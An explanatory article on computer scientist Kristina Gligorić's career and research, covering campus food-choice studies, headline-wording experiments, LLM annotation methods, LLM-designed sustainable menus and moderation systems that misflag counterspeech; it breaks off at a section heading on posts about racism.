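# Kristina Gligorić: career and research, from EPFL to Johns Hopkins

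## Who is Kristina Gligorić, and how did her career develop?

Kristina Gligorić is a computer scientist who studies human behaviour and human language through large collections of digital data. She has been an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore since autumn 2025. Before that she took a doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and worked as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford. Most of her papers deal with what people choose to eat, how they talk to each other online, or how far researchers can trust conclusions that rest on an AI system's reading of a text. (Several institutions drop the accent from her surname, so her work also turns up under "Gligoric".)

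Her field is computational social science, the study of human behaviour and society with large datasets and computational methods. To find out what students eat for lunch, for example, researchers would traditionally ask them, but people forget some of what they ate. A computational social scientist would rather use thousands of card payments from the canteen, each with a time and a list of items. These payments are digital traces, which are records that people leave as a by-product of using a system. Web searches and social media posts are other examples. Digital traces appeal to researchers largely because people don't create them to impress a researcher. But the records are incomplete, since canteen payments don't include lunches brought from home.

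### EPFL, to 2022

In *About Me*, a homepage from the third year of her doctorate, Gligorić listed five papers from 2018 and 2019. One describes a way to locate a device indoors using visible light. The other four are about text. They cover how a message changes as people pass it along, how to measure whether specialised writing is readable, what happened to tweets after Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters, and how brevity affects the style and success of social media posts. She wrote the papers on Twitter's limit and on brevity with Robert West, who supervised her doctorate and heads EPFL's Data Science Lab, and Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies behaviour on online platforms.

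The paper on brevity has "causal effects" in its title, and causal inference appears in nearly every biography of her since. These are methods for estimating what an action or event changes, as opposed to what merely occurs alongside it. Suppose two colleagues have started having lunch together and now both eat salad. One may have influenced the other, or they may have met at a gym they both joined in January, which would explain both the friendship and the salad. The gym would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Anyone who only counted salads among friends would, in that case, wrongly conclude that friendship had changed what they ate. Much of the work in her food research goes into ruling out such confounders.

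Gligorić worked with people from other fields on that research. In May 2021 she presented *Monitoring, Modelling, and Modifying Dietary Habits and Nutrition* at a workshop for joint projects between Microsoft and European research institutions. Besides West, she named four collaborators, though the listing for the talk doesn't give their individual roles. Arnaud Chiolero is an epidemiologist at the University of Fribourg. The other three worked at Microsoft: Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher with a medical degree, Ryen White, who studies how people search the web, and Emre Kıcıman, a specialist in causal inference.

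She defended her thesis, *Computational Approaches for Studying Dietary Behaviors with Digital Traces* (EPFL thesis no. 8973, 227 pages), on 14 October 2022. Martin Jaggi, who works on machine learning at EPFL, chaired the jury. The examiners were Daniel Gatica-Perez, Munmun De Choudhury and Tim Althoff, the last two of whom study health through digital traces. The thesis starts with food purchases on one campus, then turns to worldwide Google searches during the first wave of COVID-19. At the end, Gligorić critiques her own method by estimating how far social media and tracking apps can mislead researchers about what a population eats.

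By her fifth year, Gligorić was combining observational studies with experiments, according to *Kristina Gligorić*, her speaker page for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference. In an observational study, the researcher analyses what people did unprompted. In an experiment, the researcher changes something for some people and compares them with the rest. Her data came from purchase logs, the web, social media and crowdsourcing, which means recruiting many people online to do small tasks.

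Gligorić received a thesis distinction from EPFL and a Best Paper Honorable Mention from CSCW, a leading conference on how people work and socialise through computers. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science lists both in its 2024 profile, *Kristina Gligoric*.

### Stanford, to 2025

By August 2023, Gligorić was a postdoctoral scholar in Stanford's natural language processing (NLP) group. NLP is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Her adviser was Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist who has written a book about the language of food, so she could keep working on both food and language. She also held a fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public funder of research.

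Her tools did change. Social scientists had begun to use large language models (LLMs) for annotation, which means labeling texts. An LLM is an AI system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Someone who wants to know from ten thousand work emails whether managers write more politely than their staff first has to mark every email as polite or not. Human readers are slow and cost money. An LLM is faster and cheaper, but it gets some of the emails wrong.

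With Myra Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, she studied how people write about machines. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of how far a text describes non-human things as though they were human, and applies it to 15 years of research papers and the news articles that followed from them. The two also studied whether moderation software can tell a harmful remark from one quoted in order to object to it. Gligorić was second author of a study, led by the social psychologist Cinoo Lee and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, of what happens online to people who share their encounters with racism.

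Lee and Jurafsky also co-wrote the paper that has most shaped Gligorić's later research, *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2025). The statistical theory behind it came from Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès. They had already published on active inference, a way of deciding which data points are worth measuring, and Zrnic had helped develop prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large set of machine predictions with a small set of true values. With Gligorić, they adapted these ideas to text in a method called confidence-driven inference, which directs human annotators to the texts where their labels will help most and still yields a valid confidence interval.

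A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, took pairs of consecutive days from food diaries and checked how often the second day was lower in calories. In a sample of 100 pairs, it was lower 49% of the time, with an interval from 39% to 59%. On that evidence alone, people might eat noticeably less on the second day, or noticeably more. In the full set of 9,161 pairs, the figure was 50% and the interval ran only from 49% to 51%, because more data narrows the range. LLM annotations look like more data, but a researcher who treats them as error-free will report a narrow range that may be centered on the wrong value.

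In 2024–25 she held a postdoctoral fellowship from Stanford Impact Labs, a university programme for research on social problems. Stanford Impact Labs' *Kristina Gligorić* lists two aims for the fellowship, online civility and sustainable diets, under a general plan to identify what drives social behaviour and then design interventions. In 2024 she also took part in Rising Stars, a programme for early-career researchers heading for academic posts. In her Rising Stars entry, she told MIT EECS that she meant to find the harms that technology does to online conversation, explain their causes and develop remedies. She also wanted to know how AI could help people overcome the obstacles to eating plant-based food.

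She also continued to work on the Lausanne material. In December 2024 she announced a journal article on the social causes of food choice on campus, and two months later she announced a study with food scientists and chefs on what LLMs can do for sustainable food.

### Johns Hopkins, since 2025

On 30 May 2025 Gligorić (2025) announced on Bluesky that she would join the computer science department at Johns Hopkins that autumn to work on large language models, computational social science, and AI and society. She was one of nine new tenure-track faculty in the department that academic year. Another was Tiziano Piccardi, a co-author of the *AnthroScore* paper. EPFL Alumni's *Meet 15 graduates from the Doctoral Program in Computer and Communication Sciences* (2025) dates both their doctorates to 2022.

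In November 2025 she advertised several doctoral places for autumn 2026. She asked for students who wanted to work on AI for the social sciences and human behaviour, social NLP (language technology as it relates to social life), or LLMs in a practical domain they cared about, such as food.

The papers that followed in 2026 are mostly about method. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) addresses questions that have no single right answer, such as how offensive a comment is. Younger and older readers may disagree, and an LLM may reflect one group's views better than the other's. Navya Mehrotra works at Johns Hopkins and Adam Visokay at the University of California, Berkeley. They released their code under the name JHU-CSS, presumably for computational social science at Johns Hopkins.

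The other new collaborator of this period is Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who supervised the 2026 paper on p-hacking jointly with Gligorić. Its first author is Maria Thomas of Johns Hopkins. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a statistically significant or otherwise desired result appears. Thomas and colleagues open with the case of Brian Wansink's food research laboratory at Cornell, which had reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators later found that the laboratory had frequently sliced and reanalysed its data until it got a significant result. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

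The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publicly fix a study's hypotheses and analysis before anyone knows the results. With LLMs, however, a researcher can quietly run the study many times before preregistering it, because the model is always available. Thomas and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers commit in advance to using a model that no company has yet released. Shah had earlier published on peer review and on the failings of automated research systems. It looks very much as if each supervisor contributed one of the paper's two test cases, peer reviews and food diaries.

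### Talks, tutorials and public comments

Other researchers mostly learn about her views through papers and conferences. In spring 2025 she gave a talk on LLM annotation at NAACL, a major NLP conference, and in July she co-organised a practical tutorial at IC2S2, a conference on computational social science. Attendees learned how to combine survey software and paid online participants with an LLM's labels and still get valid estimates. She put the code and materials online.

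She has also spoken to people who use this kind of research to make decisions. In September 2025 she presented the moderation work at Stanford's Trust and Safety Research Conference, which draws people from technology companies as well as universities. Bernard (2025) reported on the talk in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* for the news site Tech Policy Press. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a set of slides for survey producers hosted by the US National Academies, Gligorić put the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggested that LLMs simulating respondents could help test questions before real people see them. She added that the models remain poor at predicting what any one person eats. Her case study was a 2026 paper written with West and three others, which continued the Lausanne partnership after two changes of university.

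Gligorić mostly uses Bluesky to announce papers, talks and vacancies. In November 2024, however, she wrote that something had always felt misguided about "the overemphasis on p-hacking, reporting requirements, and restricted data use". Nineteen months later she jointly supervised a paper on how to prevent p-hacking. Her emphasis has clearly shifted, though the two positions are compatible. Anyone with an LLM can easily reword a prompt and rerun an analysis, which makes p-hacking a much worse problem than it was.

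## What has she found about how people choose food?

Gligorić's best-supported finding about food is that people on a university campus partly copy those they eat with. The evidence comes from about 38 million purchases made at EPFL's campus restaurants, cafés and vending machines between 2010 and 2018. Customers made roughly 18 million of these with a staff or student badge, which let researchers follow the purchases of some 38,700 anonymous people over time. The median person stayed in the records for 578 days and bought something 188 times.

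Vegetarian dishes rose from about 4% of meals on campus in 2012 to about 8% in 2018, according to *Measuring and shaping the nutritional environment via food sales logs* (2024). Energy drinks' share of purchases was 22% larger in exam weeks than during the semester, and beer's share was 20% smaller.

Influence is harder to detect, because friends may eat alike without having influenced each other, like the two colleagues who met at a gym. People tend to choose friends who resemble them, which social scientists call homophily. Friends also tend to use the same canteen, so they choose from the same dishes.

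### New eating partners

In *Formation of Social Ties Influences Food Choice* (2021), Gligorić, White and colleagues studied people who had just started eating with someone.

The researchers had to infer friendships because the till records didn't include them. They counted two people as regular eating partners if they had paid one straight after the other at the same till, within a minute, on at least ten occasions, and dated the partnership from the first. To check this method, they used a campus sustainability contest in which 1,031 people competed in teams. Of the pairs of contestants identified as eating partners, 72% were teammates. New partnerships also clustered at the start of autumn classes, when students meet new people.

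To measure diet, the researchers had two nutritional epidemiologists classify the items as healthy (+1), unhealthy (−1) or unclassifiable (0), and a third settle their disagreements. A person's score is the average over everything they bought.

The study covers people who had no regular eating partner for six months, then gained one and no other for the next six months. Some of the new partners had a healthy score beforehand and others an unhealthy one. Comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading, because people tended to pair up with others who ate like them (homophily). A statistical model using only a person's earlier purchases could predict rather well which kind of partner they would get, and the most useful predictor was how healthily they already ate.

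The researchers matched each person who gained a healthy-eating partner with a similar person who gained an unhealthy-eating one. The two partnerships had to begin in the same month. The two people had to favour the same shop, have scores on the same side of zero, and have a similar predicted chance of gaining a healthy-eating partner. The researchers also checked that the two groups bought food about equally often and made similar shares of their purchases at lunchtime. The matching left 415 pairs.

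The last step is a calculation called difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at −0.20. Ana, with a healthy-eating partner, rises to −0.12, while Ben, with an unhealthy-eating one, rises to −0.17. The estimated effect is Ana's change minus Ben's:

(−0.12 − (−0.20)) − (−0.17 − (−0.20)) = 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05

Subtracting Ben's change removes the effect of anything that influenced them both, such as exams or a new menu. Across the real pairs, the average difference was 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.076. That is a small shift, equivalent to replacing two or three unhealthy items with healthy ones in every hundred purchases.

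People may have added healthy items without replacing unhealthy ones, though. Over six months, those with healthy-eating partners bought about 5.7 more healthy items than their counterparts. They also bought about 1.1 fewer unhealthy items, but the interval for that figure includes zero. The biggest increases were in coffee (around four extra cups) and lunch meals (around two). Since the scoring treats unsweetened drinks as healthy, some of the improvement may simply come from more coffee breaks with a new friend.

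The matching accounts for the season, the shop and tastes visible in past purchases. It can't account for something that changes at the same moment as the partnership, so the colleagues from the gym would still look like a case of influence. Gligorić and colleagues calculated that the result could lose its statistical significance if such a hidden factor shifted the chances within a matched pair from 50:50 to a little beyond 54:46. They describe the study as insensitive to small biases, which is fair, but a moderate bias could be enough to overturn the result.

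### Copying in the queue

In a later study, *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024), Gligorić, Chiolero and colleagues looked at what happens when two people who often eat together reach the till one after the other. The second person may well have seen what the first one took.

The researchers found 509,220 such moments, with an average of 14 seconds between the two payments. They looked only at cases where both people bought a meal at lunch, or a coffee or tea at other times, and checked whether each also took an extra such as a dessert, a piece of fruit or a condiment.

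Suppose Marie pays first on two days, each time with a regular companion behind her. She takes a dessert on Monday but not on Thursday. The researchers would match these two lunches if they took place in the same shop and dessert was available and about equally popular on both days. Because Marie is in both lunches, her general fondness for dessert can't explain any difference between them. The researchers would then compare whether the person behind her took dessert on each day.

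Across 48,493 matched pairs and all the extras combined, the second person bought the extra 31.26% of the time when the first had bought it, and 17.04% of the time when the first had not. That is an increase of 14.22 percentage points, or 83%. In 12,119 pairs, the second person bought the extra only on the occasion when the first did, compared with 5,221 pairs in which the second person bought it only on the occasion when the first did not. These two numbers should be about equal if the first person's choice made no difference.

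Among the lunch extras, people copied condiments most (a gap of 24 points) and soft drinks least (10 points). The gap was 21 points for afternoon pastries and only 6 for breakfast desserts. It was larger for the main dish than for any extra, at 32 points for the choice between vegetarian and meat.

Students copied more than staff did. The effect was 18 points when a student followed a student and 10 when one staff member followed another. But the researchers had to estimate most people's status with a model, and in the small group whose status they knew, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. The effect was also larger for younger followers, at 18 points for those aged 22 or under and 4 points for those over 32.

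The difference can't be due to everybody buying, say, an unusually good tart on Monday. When the researchers replaced the first person with a random customer from the same queue at the same time of day, the difference dropped from 14 points to 1. But the random customer is usually a stranger, so the test removes the friendship as well as the place in the queue. Two friends who had agreed on dessert while walking over would produce the same pattern.

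Gligorić and colleagues found that the effect depends on who goes first, which it shouldn't if the pair had already agreed. The effect is also stronger when the two payments are closer together. They conclude that advance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain some of it.

Another gap is that the matching holds the first person constant but lets the second vary. If Marie mostly takes dessert when she is with a friend who has a sweet tooth, it will look as though the friend copied her. The result is still much sturdier than the one about new partners, at least for some foods. A hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of the first person's purchase about sevenfold between matched lunches to make the condiment finding lose significance. A factor of 1.4 would be enough for breakfast pastries, and 1.17 for the 2021 study of new partners.

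The researchers suggest that canteens could let people order ahead, before they see anyone else's tray, or give students who buy nutritious food a voucher to bring a friend. They add that taxes and regulation are probably necessary for large and lasting change.

### Searches and photographs as evidence

People on one Swiss campus, many of them young, don't represent the world's population. Gligorić, Chiolero and colleagues (2022) studied a wider population in *Population-scale dietary interests during the COVID-19 pandemic*, using Google searches for 1,432 foods in 18 countries. They identified the week in 2020 when people in each country abruptly began to stay at home, then compared the change in searches around that time with the change in the same weeks of 2019 to remove the usual seasonal pattern.

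Interest in food jumped. In the 13 countries with a Christian majority, the surge peaked at an average of 1.9 times the rise in Christmas week. Searches for pastries, bread and pies grew most, by up to three times. Sweden, Denmark and Japan, which had the mildest restrictions, saw no notable overall increase, so staying at home looks like a better explanation than news about the virus. The searches don't show whether people ate more, because someone who used to buy bread and now bakes it will search for a recipe without eating more bread.

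The same year, Gligorić, Đorđević and West (2022) studied this problem directly in *Biased Bytes*. They compared food photographs from Twitter in Switzerland with Swiss photographs from MyFoodRepo, an app whose volunteers photograph everything they eat. Online workers judged how tasty, healthy and high in calories the food looked.

Bread was 2.5 times as common in the app as on Twitter, while cake was 12 times as common on Twitter. Within a single type of food, such as pizza, the tweeted version looked tastier. A typical tweeted dish would rank among the tastiest-looking 26% of dishes in the app.

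Neither source is a direct record of the Swiss diet, so the comparison shows only that at least one of them misrepresents it. Gligorić and colleagues think the app is less likely to be the main cause of the discrepancy, because its users are supposed to record every meal. That seems right, although people willing to photograph all their food may not eat like the rest of the population.

The paper also lists searches and purchase records among the "more distant proxies" for eating, so its warning extends to Gligorić's other studies. It matters less for some that compare a person's purchases before and after a change. If someone brings lunch from home twice a week both before and after meeting a new partner, the same number of meals is missing from each period, and the comparison still holds. But if the new partner draws them into the canteen more often, their purchases would change even if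 their diet didn't.

### Designing food with language models

At Stanford, Gligorić moved from measuring people's food choices to trying to change them. Food production causes about a third of the greenhouse gas emissions from human activity. In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, Anna Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025) examined whether LLMs could help reduce those emissions. Gligorić was the senior author of the study, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

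The team tested six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta. These all date from 2023 or 2024, and their weaknesses may not carry over to current models. Interviews with chefs and food scientists led to four tasks:

- plan experiments to improve a plant-based product after a taste test
- redesign a restaurant menu to reduce its emissions
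- predict how a plant-based product will taste from its ingredients and nutrition label
- predict which of two recipes people will prefer

The first task went best. Food scientists and o1-preview each proposed experiments for 30 products, such as a plant-based bacon that tasters had found too soft. Other food scientists then rated the proposals without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. They estimated that working with the model would save them 45% of their time, compared with 22% for working with the human expert. These savings are guesses, though, because nobody ran the experiments.

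The models were weaker at prediction. Given two plant-based products, the best model correctly picked the one that scored higher on a measure such as meatiness or saltiness 64% of the time. A simple rule based on the nutrition label, such as "more protein means meatier", was right 67% of the time. On online recipes the best model also scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The models did worst when both dishes were vegetarian, which is a problem for a tool meant to promote vegetarian food.

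For the menu task, the researchers gave each model a 36-dish menu based on popular British takeaway orders. They told it to cut the emissions of what people would order by at least 75% without reducing customer satisfaction or worsening costs, nutrition, preparation time or animal welfare. Two models couldn't stick to the required format or ingredients. The others removed all the meat, which meets the emissions target, but customers who eat meat tend not to like it. People who saw o1-preview's menu rated their satisfaction at 6.5 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for the original.

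Anna Thomas and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at balancing several goals at once, and gave that part of the job to combinatorial optimisation. This is a family of mathematical methods for finding the best combination of items within fixed limits. An LLM first invented 20 vegetarian or vegan dishes, which made 56 together with the original 36. It then rated how much American meat-eaters would like each one. Finally, an ordinary optimisation program chose 36 dishes so as to make this sum as large as possible:

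Σ pᵢxᵢ + λd(x)

Here xᵢ is 1 if dish i is on the menu and 0 if it isn't, and pᵢ is the LLM's rating of the dish. The term d(x) rewards variety, and λ sets how much variety counts. The program had to keep expected emissions, estimated by assuming that people order highly rated dishes more often, at or below a quarter of the original level. It also had to avoid increasing the number of animals killed, which rules out the usual approach of replacing beef with chicken. That swap lowers emissions but kills many more animals for the same weight of meat.

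With o1-preview as the LLM, the emissions of the dishes people chose fell by 79%. Average satisfaction was 8.44, compared with 8.40 for the original menu.

The restaurant was hypothetical, however, and no one ate the food. People in the United States, recruited online, read a menu, made a selection and rated their satisfaction with their "set of choices" from 1 to 10. The score therefore measures the menu's appeal, not whether people would enjoy the food. Only about 50 people saw each version, so the researchers could have missed a modest fall in satisfaction. Also, o1-preview was the best of five models that the team combined with the optimiser. With the other four, average satisfaction was between 7.3 and 7.8.

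Much of the success seems to have come from the writing. When the researchers replaced o1-preview's descriptions with plain lists of ingredients, the share of orders that went to its new dishes fell from 44% to 20%. In an interview for The Bittman Project's *Are Better Menus a Key to Fighting Climate Change?* (2025), Gligorić gave the example of an LLM turning "salted tofu" into "veggie Asian bowl". (The article also presents swapping beef for chicken as part of the method, which doesn't match the paper.)

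A model could presumably help sell unhealthy food in the same way. Gligorić told The Bittman Project that she was "not extremely worried", because the food industry has worked on persuasion for decades. She expects LLMs to add little to the marketing of unhealthy food and much more to that of healthy and sustainable food. This is plausible, since professional copywriters have long promoted foods like burgers but have mostly neglected foods like lentils. But the study didn't test it, and the paper lists the development of unhealthy food with LLMs as a concern. A cheap model could also give small sellers of junk food marketing skills that only large companies could previously afford.

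Gligorić, Jurafsky and Anna Thomas later joined 14 other researchers in writing *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (Datta, Buehler and colleagues, 2025), a review of what AI can do for food development. It follows a product from raw ingredients through fermentation, texture and manufacturing to the recipe. *Nature Food* published the review in 2026.

The review partly fills the largest gap in the menu study by covering work in which people ate the food. Another team trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes and served some of the burgers it generated in a restaurant. In blind tests, some scored higher than the Big Mac on flavour, texture and overall liking. Datta and colleagues also write that some LLMs now match expert food scientists at modelling preferences. The 2025 study hadn't shown that, because experts didn't do the prediction tasks in it.

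However, the review warns that LLMs have limited knowledge of food safety and don't understand what happens at the molecular level, so they can produce recipes that are unsafe to eat. Optimising for taste and emissions may also hide problems with allergens or nutrition. The review recommends that human experts check the results and that cooks be free to adapt recipes to their own needs and culture.

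## What has she found about language online and the machines that judge it?

At EPFL, Gligorić found in experiments on tweets and news headlines that wording alone can change how people respond to a message, though usually not by much. At Stanford, she studied the AI systems that help decide which posts stay online and found that they often flag people who repeat a hateful or false claim to counter it.

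### Shorter tweets

Short tweets may succeed because they are short, or because good writers tend to be concise. Researchers had tried to separate these explanations by comparing similar tweets, with conflicting results. One team compared pairs of tweets in which the same person shared the same link, and found that the longer one usually got more retweets. Gligorić, Anderson and West found a mild advantage for tweets that people had shortened to fit Twitter's old limit of 140 characters. Neither team could be sure that the tweets they compared meant the same thing.

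Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019), in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, therefore paid people to rewrite tweets. They started with 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters by users with few followers, and wrote three questions about the content of each. Workers recruited online then shortened every tweet to eight different lengths, from about 40 characters to about 215, without dropping anything important. Another worker, who saw only the short version, had to answer the three questions. If any answer was wrong, someone else shortened the tweet again. (The researchers waived this rule for the very shortest versions, which couldn't hold the full meaning.)

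Finally, 623 other people looked at pairs of original and edited versions and guessed which version would get more retweets. Each pair received 50 votes, 27,000 in total.

People who shorten a tweet may also correct its mistakes. To allow for this, the researchers included a lightly edited version of each tweet, only one to five characters shorter. It beat the original for 65% of the tweets, so tidying up explains much of the benefit. Cutting more helped further, and versions that were 10–20% shorter did best. On average, people could cut 30–40%, down to about 165 characters, before a tweet did worse than the lightly edited version.

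The check on meaning was imperfect. When someone cut a tweet about recovering from addiction to about a third of its length, it lost the point that recovery is hard, yet the shorter version passed the check and narrowly beat the original. The study also relied on workers' guesses about which version would be retweeted more and didn't measure actual retweets. In earlier research, the majority vote of 39 such workers had identified the more shared of two tweets 73% of the time.

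When people shortened the tweets, they kept 64% of the words for negative emotions and 54% of the words for positive ones. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the design of social media unintentionally promotes negativity. That is a lot to infer from 60 edited tweets, particularly because the editors were trying to preserve someone else's meaning.

### Headlines for the same story

Gligorić returned to negative words in a study of news headlines, which she did at EPFL but not as part of her thesis. The data came from Upworthy, an American website that drew 80 million visitors in November 2013 and became known for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story and compared them in an A/B test, which showed each visitor one headline at random and recorded how often people clicked on each. In one test, people clicked on one headline 12.3% of the times it appeared, and on another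 only 5.5%.

A headline with the word "awful" might get more clicks than one with the word "lovely" because the first is about a shipwreck and the second about a garden, and readers prefer shipwrecks. The story would then be a confounder. If both headlines lead to the same story, appear with the same picture and are shown to visitors at random, the difference in clicks must come from the headlines.

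Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used an archive of 32,487 of these experiments, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The archive's curators first released 4,873 of them, which the team used to develop its predictions and method. *PLOS ONE* reviewed and published the predictions and method in 2021. The researchers received the remaining experiments only after that, and these yielded 24,333 pairs of headlines for the main test.

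They made eleven predictions about wording and tested them together in a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each feature a coefficient, β. If two headlines differ in only one feature, the model puts the chance that the headline with that feature gets the higher click rate at:

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For negative words β is 0.18, which gives a chance of 54%. The same calculation for all eleven features gives these results:

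| Feature of the headline | Predicted effect on clicks | Chance of beating its rival | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | more | 56% | yes |
| "he", "she", "it" | more | 55% | yes |
| Negative-emotion words | more | 54% | yes |
| "a", "an" | more | 53% | yes |
| "they", "them" | more | 52% | yes |
| Longer than its rival | more | 52% | yes |
| "you", "your" | more | 51% | no |
| "the" | fewer | 51% | no |
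| Easier to read than its rival | fewer | 50% | no |
| Positive-emotion words | fewer | 49% | no |
| "we", "us", "our" | fewer | 46% | yes |

The effects are small. A model that used all eleven features and was fitted to the first batch of data picked the better headline in 54% of the new pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the pairs with the largest differences in clicks, it was right only 58% of the time.

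Professionals may do no better. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) showed professional writers, many of them journalists, six pairs of headlines that *The Washington Post* had tested. On average, the writers picked the winner in 3.09 of the six pairs, about what they would get by guessing.

Random assignment shows that one headline did better than another, but not which words were responsible. Upworthy's editors rewrote whole headlines, so a version with "awful" in it may also have given away more of the story. Gligorić and colleagues reply that their eleven features are barely correlated with each other. This makes it unlikely that they mistook one feature's effect for another's, but something they didn't measure could still have contributed.

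Longer headlines did slightly better, but shorter tweets did better than longer ones. These results are compatible because the shortened tweets had to keep their meaning, while a longer headline can tell the reader more.

### What later headline research found

After publication, Matias (2024), a Cornell researcher who helped create the archive, reported that 22% of the tests, from June 2013 to January 2014, were probably not properly random. Upworthy seems to have shown everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next, instead of choosing one separately for each visitor. Gligorić's team reran its analysis without these tests and got almost identical results.

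A separate analysis of the same archive supports the finding about negative words. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) estimated that each negative word raises the click rate by 2.3%, which would take a typical Upworthy headline from 1.39% to about 1.42%. They also found that each positive word lowers the rate by 1.0%. Gligorić also estimated a decrease for positive words, but it wasn't statistically significant.

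Both teams studied Upworthy, so their agreement is weak evidence about other sites. Gligorić and colleagues expected the psychology behind the effect to apply to other kinds of content. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint that covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, casts doubt on this. Negative wording had no effect on average, but the results varied sharply from one platform to another. Follow-up experiments suggest that they depend on what readers want from the news. Negative words probably did attract Upworthy's readers, but editors elsewhere shouldn't assume they will attract theirs.

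Facebook data seem to point the opposite way from Upworthy's. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions, such as likes, and 13% fewer comments. These data are weaker evidence about wording because the posts were about different stories. People may also click on bad news without wanting to "like" it.

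The findings on readability conflict more directly. Shulman and colleagues found that simpler headlines got more clicks at both *The Washington Post* and Upworthy, and that readability contributed to this. Gligorić had found no significant effect of readability. One possible reason is that her team recorded only which of two headlines was easier to read, not how much easier. In any case, the effect at Upworthy was tiny. Shulman and colleagues also found that longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy but not at the *Post*.

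General rules may predict so little because a headline's success depends on the alternatives it is tested against. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) analysed 8,977 headline experiments and found that concrete detail helps when the alternatives are too vague, but hurts when they are already very specific.

### Quoting a claim to refute it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word to talk about what it refers to, as in "Bananas have a peel", and mentioning it to talk about the word itself, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters". This use-mention distinction also covers the difference between making a claim and reporting that somebody made it.

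Someone who writes "The claim that the vaccine alters DNA is wrong" repeats a false claim in order to refute it. This is counterspeech, or speech that answers hateful or false content. Platforms such as TikTok explicitly allow it, but moderation software that reacts to the words alone may remove counterspeech along with the content it answers.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how often language systems mistake mentioning harmful language for using it. They collected harmful statements paired with replies. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited volunteers wrote the replies to misinformation, much of it about COVID-19 vaccines.

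In the first test, models had to classify each text as using harmful language or only mentioning it. GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation.

In the second test, which was closer to real moderation, the model had to decide whether a text was itself hateful or misleading. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech, give or take 5 percentage points, and 10% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 11% and 22%, respectively. Older tools did worse. The toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation service, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and one misinformation detector wrongly flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

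The two kinds of error were linked. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified in the first test, compared with 4.5% of the others. Particular words also seemed to affect the results more than they should. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies to hatred of Jewish people but less than 1% of the replies to hatred of migrants. Replies to vaccine misinformation were less likely to be flagged if they contained blunt words like "fake" or "lies". Quotation marks, which ought to make a mention obvious, were associated with more errors.

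As a remedy, the researchers explained the distinction in the prompt. They told the model that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave it some examples and had it reason step by step before it answered, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's results changed as follows:

| | Original prompt | Prompt with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | 8.9% | 1.6% |
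| Replies wrongly flagged as misinformation | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Hate speech correctly flagged | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Misinformation correctly flagged | 92.0% | 89.6% |

Most of the wrongly flagged replies are no longer flagged, while about two more harmful posts in every hundred get through. That looks like a good trade for these texts, whose writers weren't trying to fool the system. But if a platform announced that it allowed mentions, some users would present their own abuse as a quotation. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that people sometimes use counterspeech to harass political opponents. They recommend more testing before platforms adopt specific rules.

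GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 2024 error rates are mainly of historical interest. But according to Bernard, Gligorić reported at the Stanford conference in September 2025 that LLMs, including the latest commercial ones, still confused counterspeech with the speech it opposes in at least 15–20% of cases. Chain-of-thought prompting again reduced the errors substantially. It isn't clear whether the newer figure refers to telling use from mention or to moderation, so it can't be used to measure how much models had improved since GPT-4.

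Platforms were meanwhile relying more on such models for moderation. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use LLMs to get a second opinion on some content, and in August TikTok said it would lay off moderators and use AI instead.

### Posts about racism

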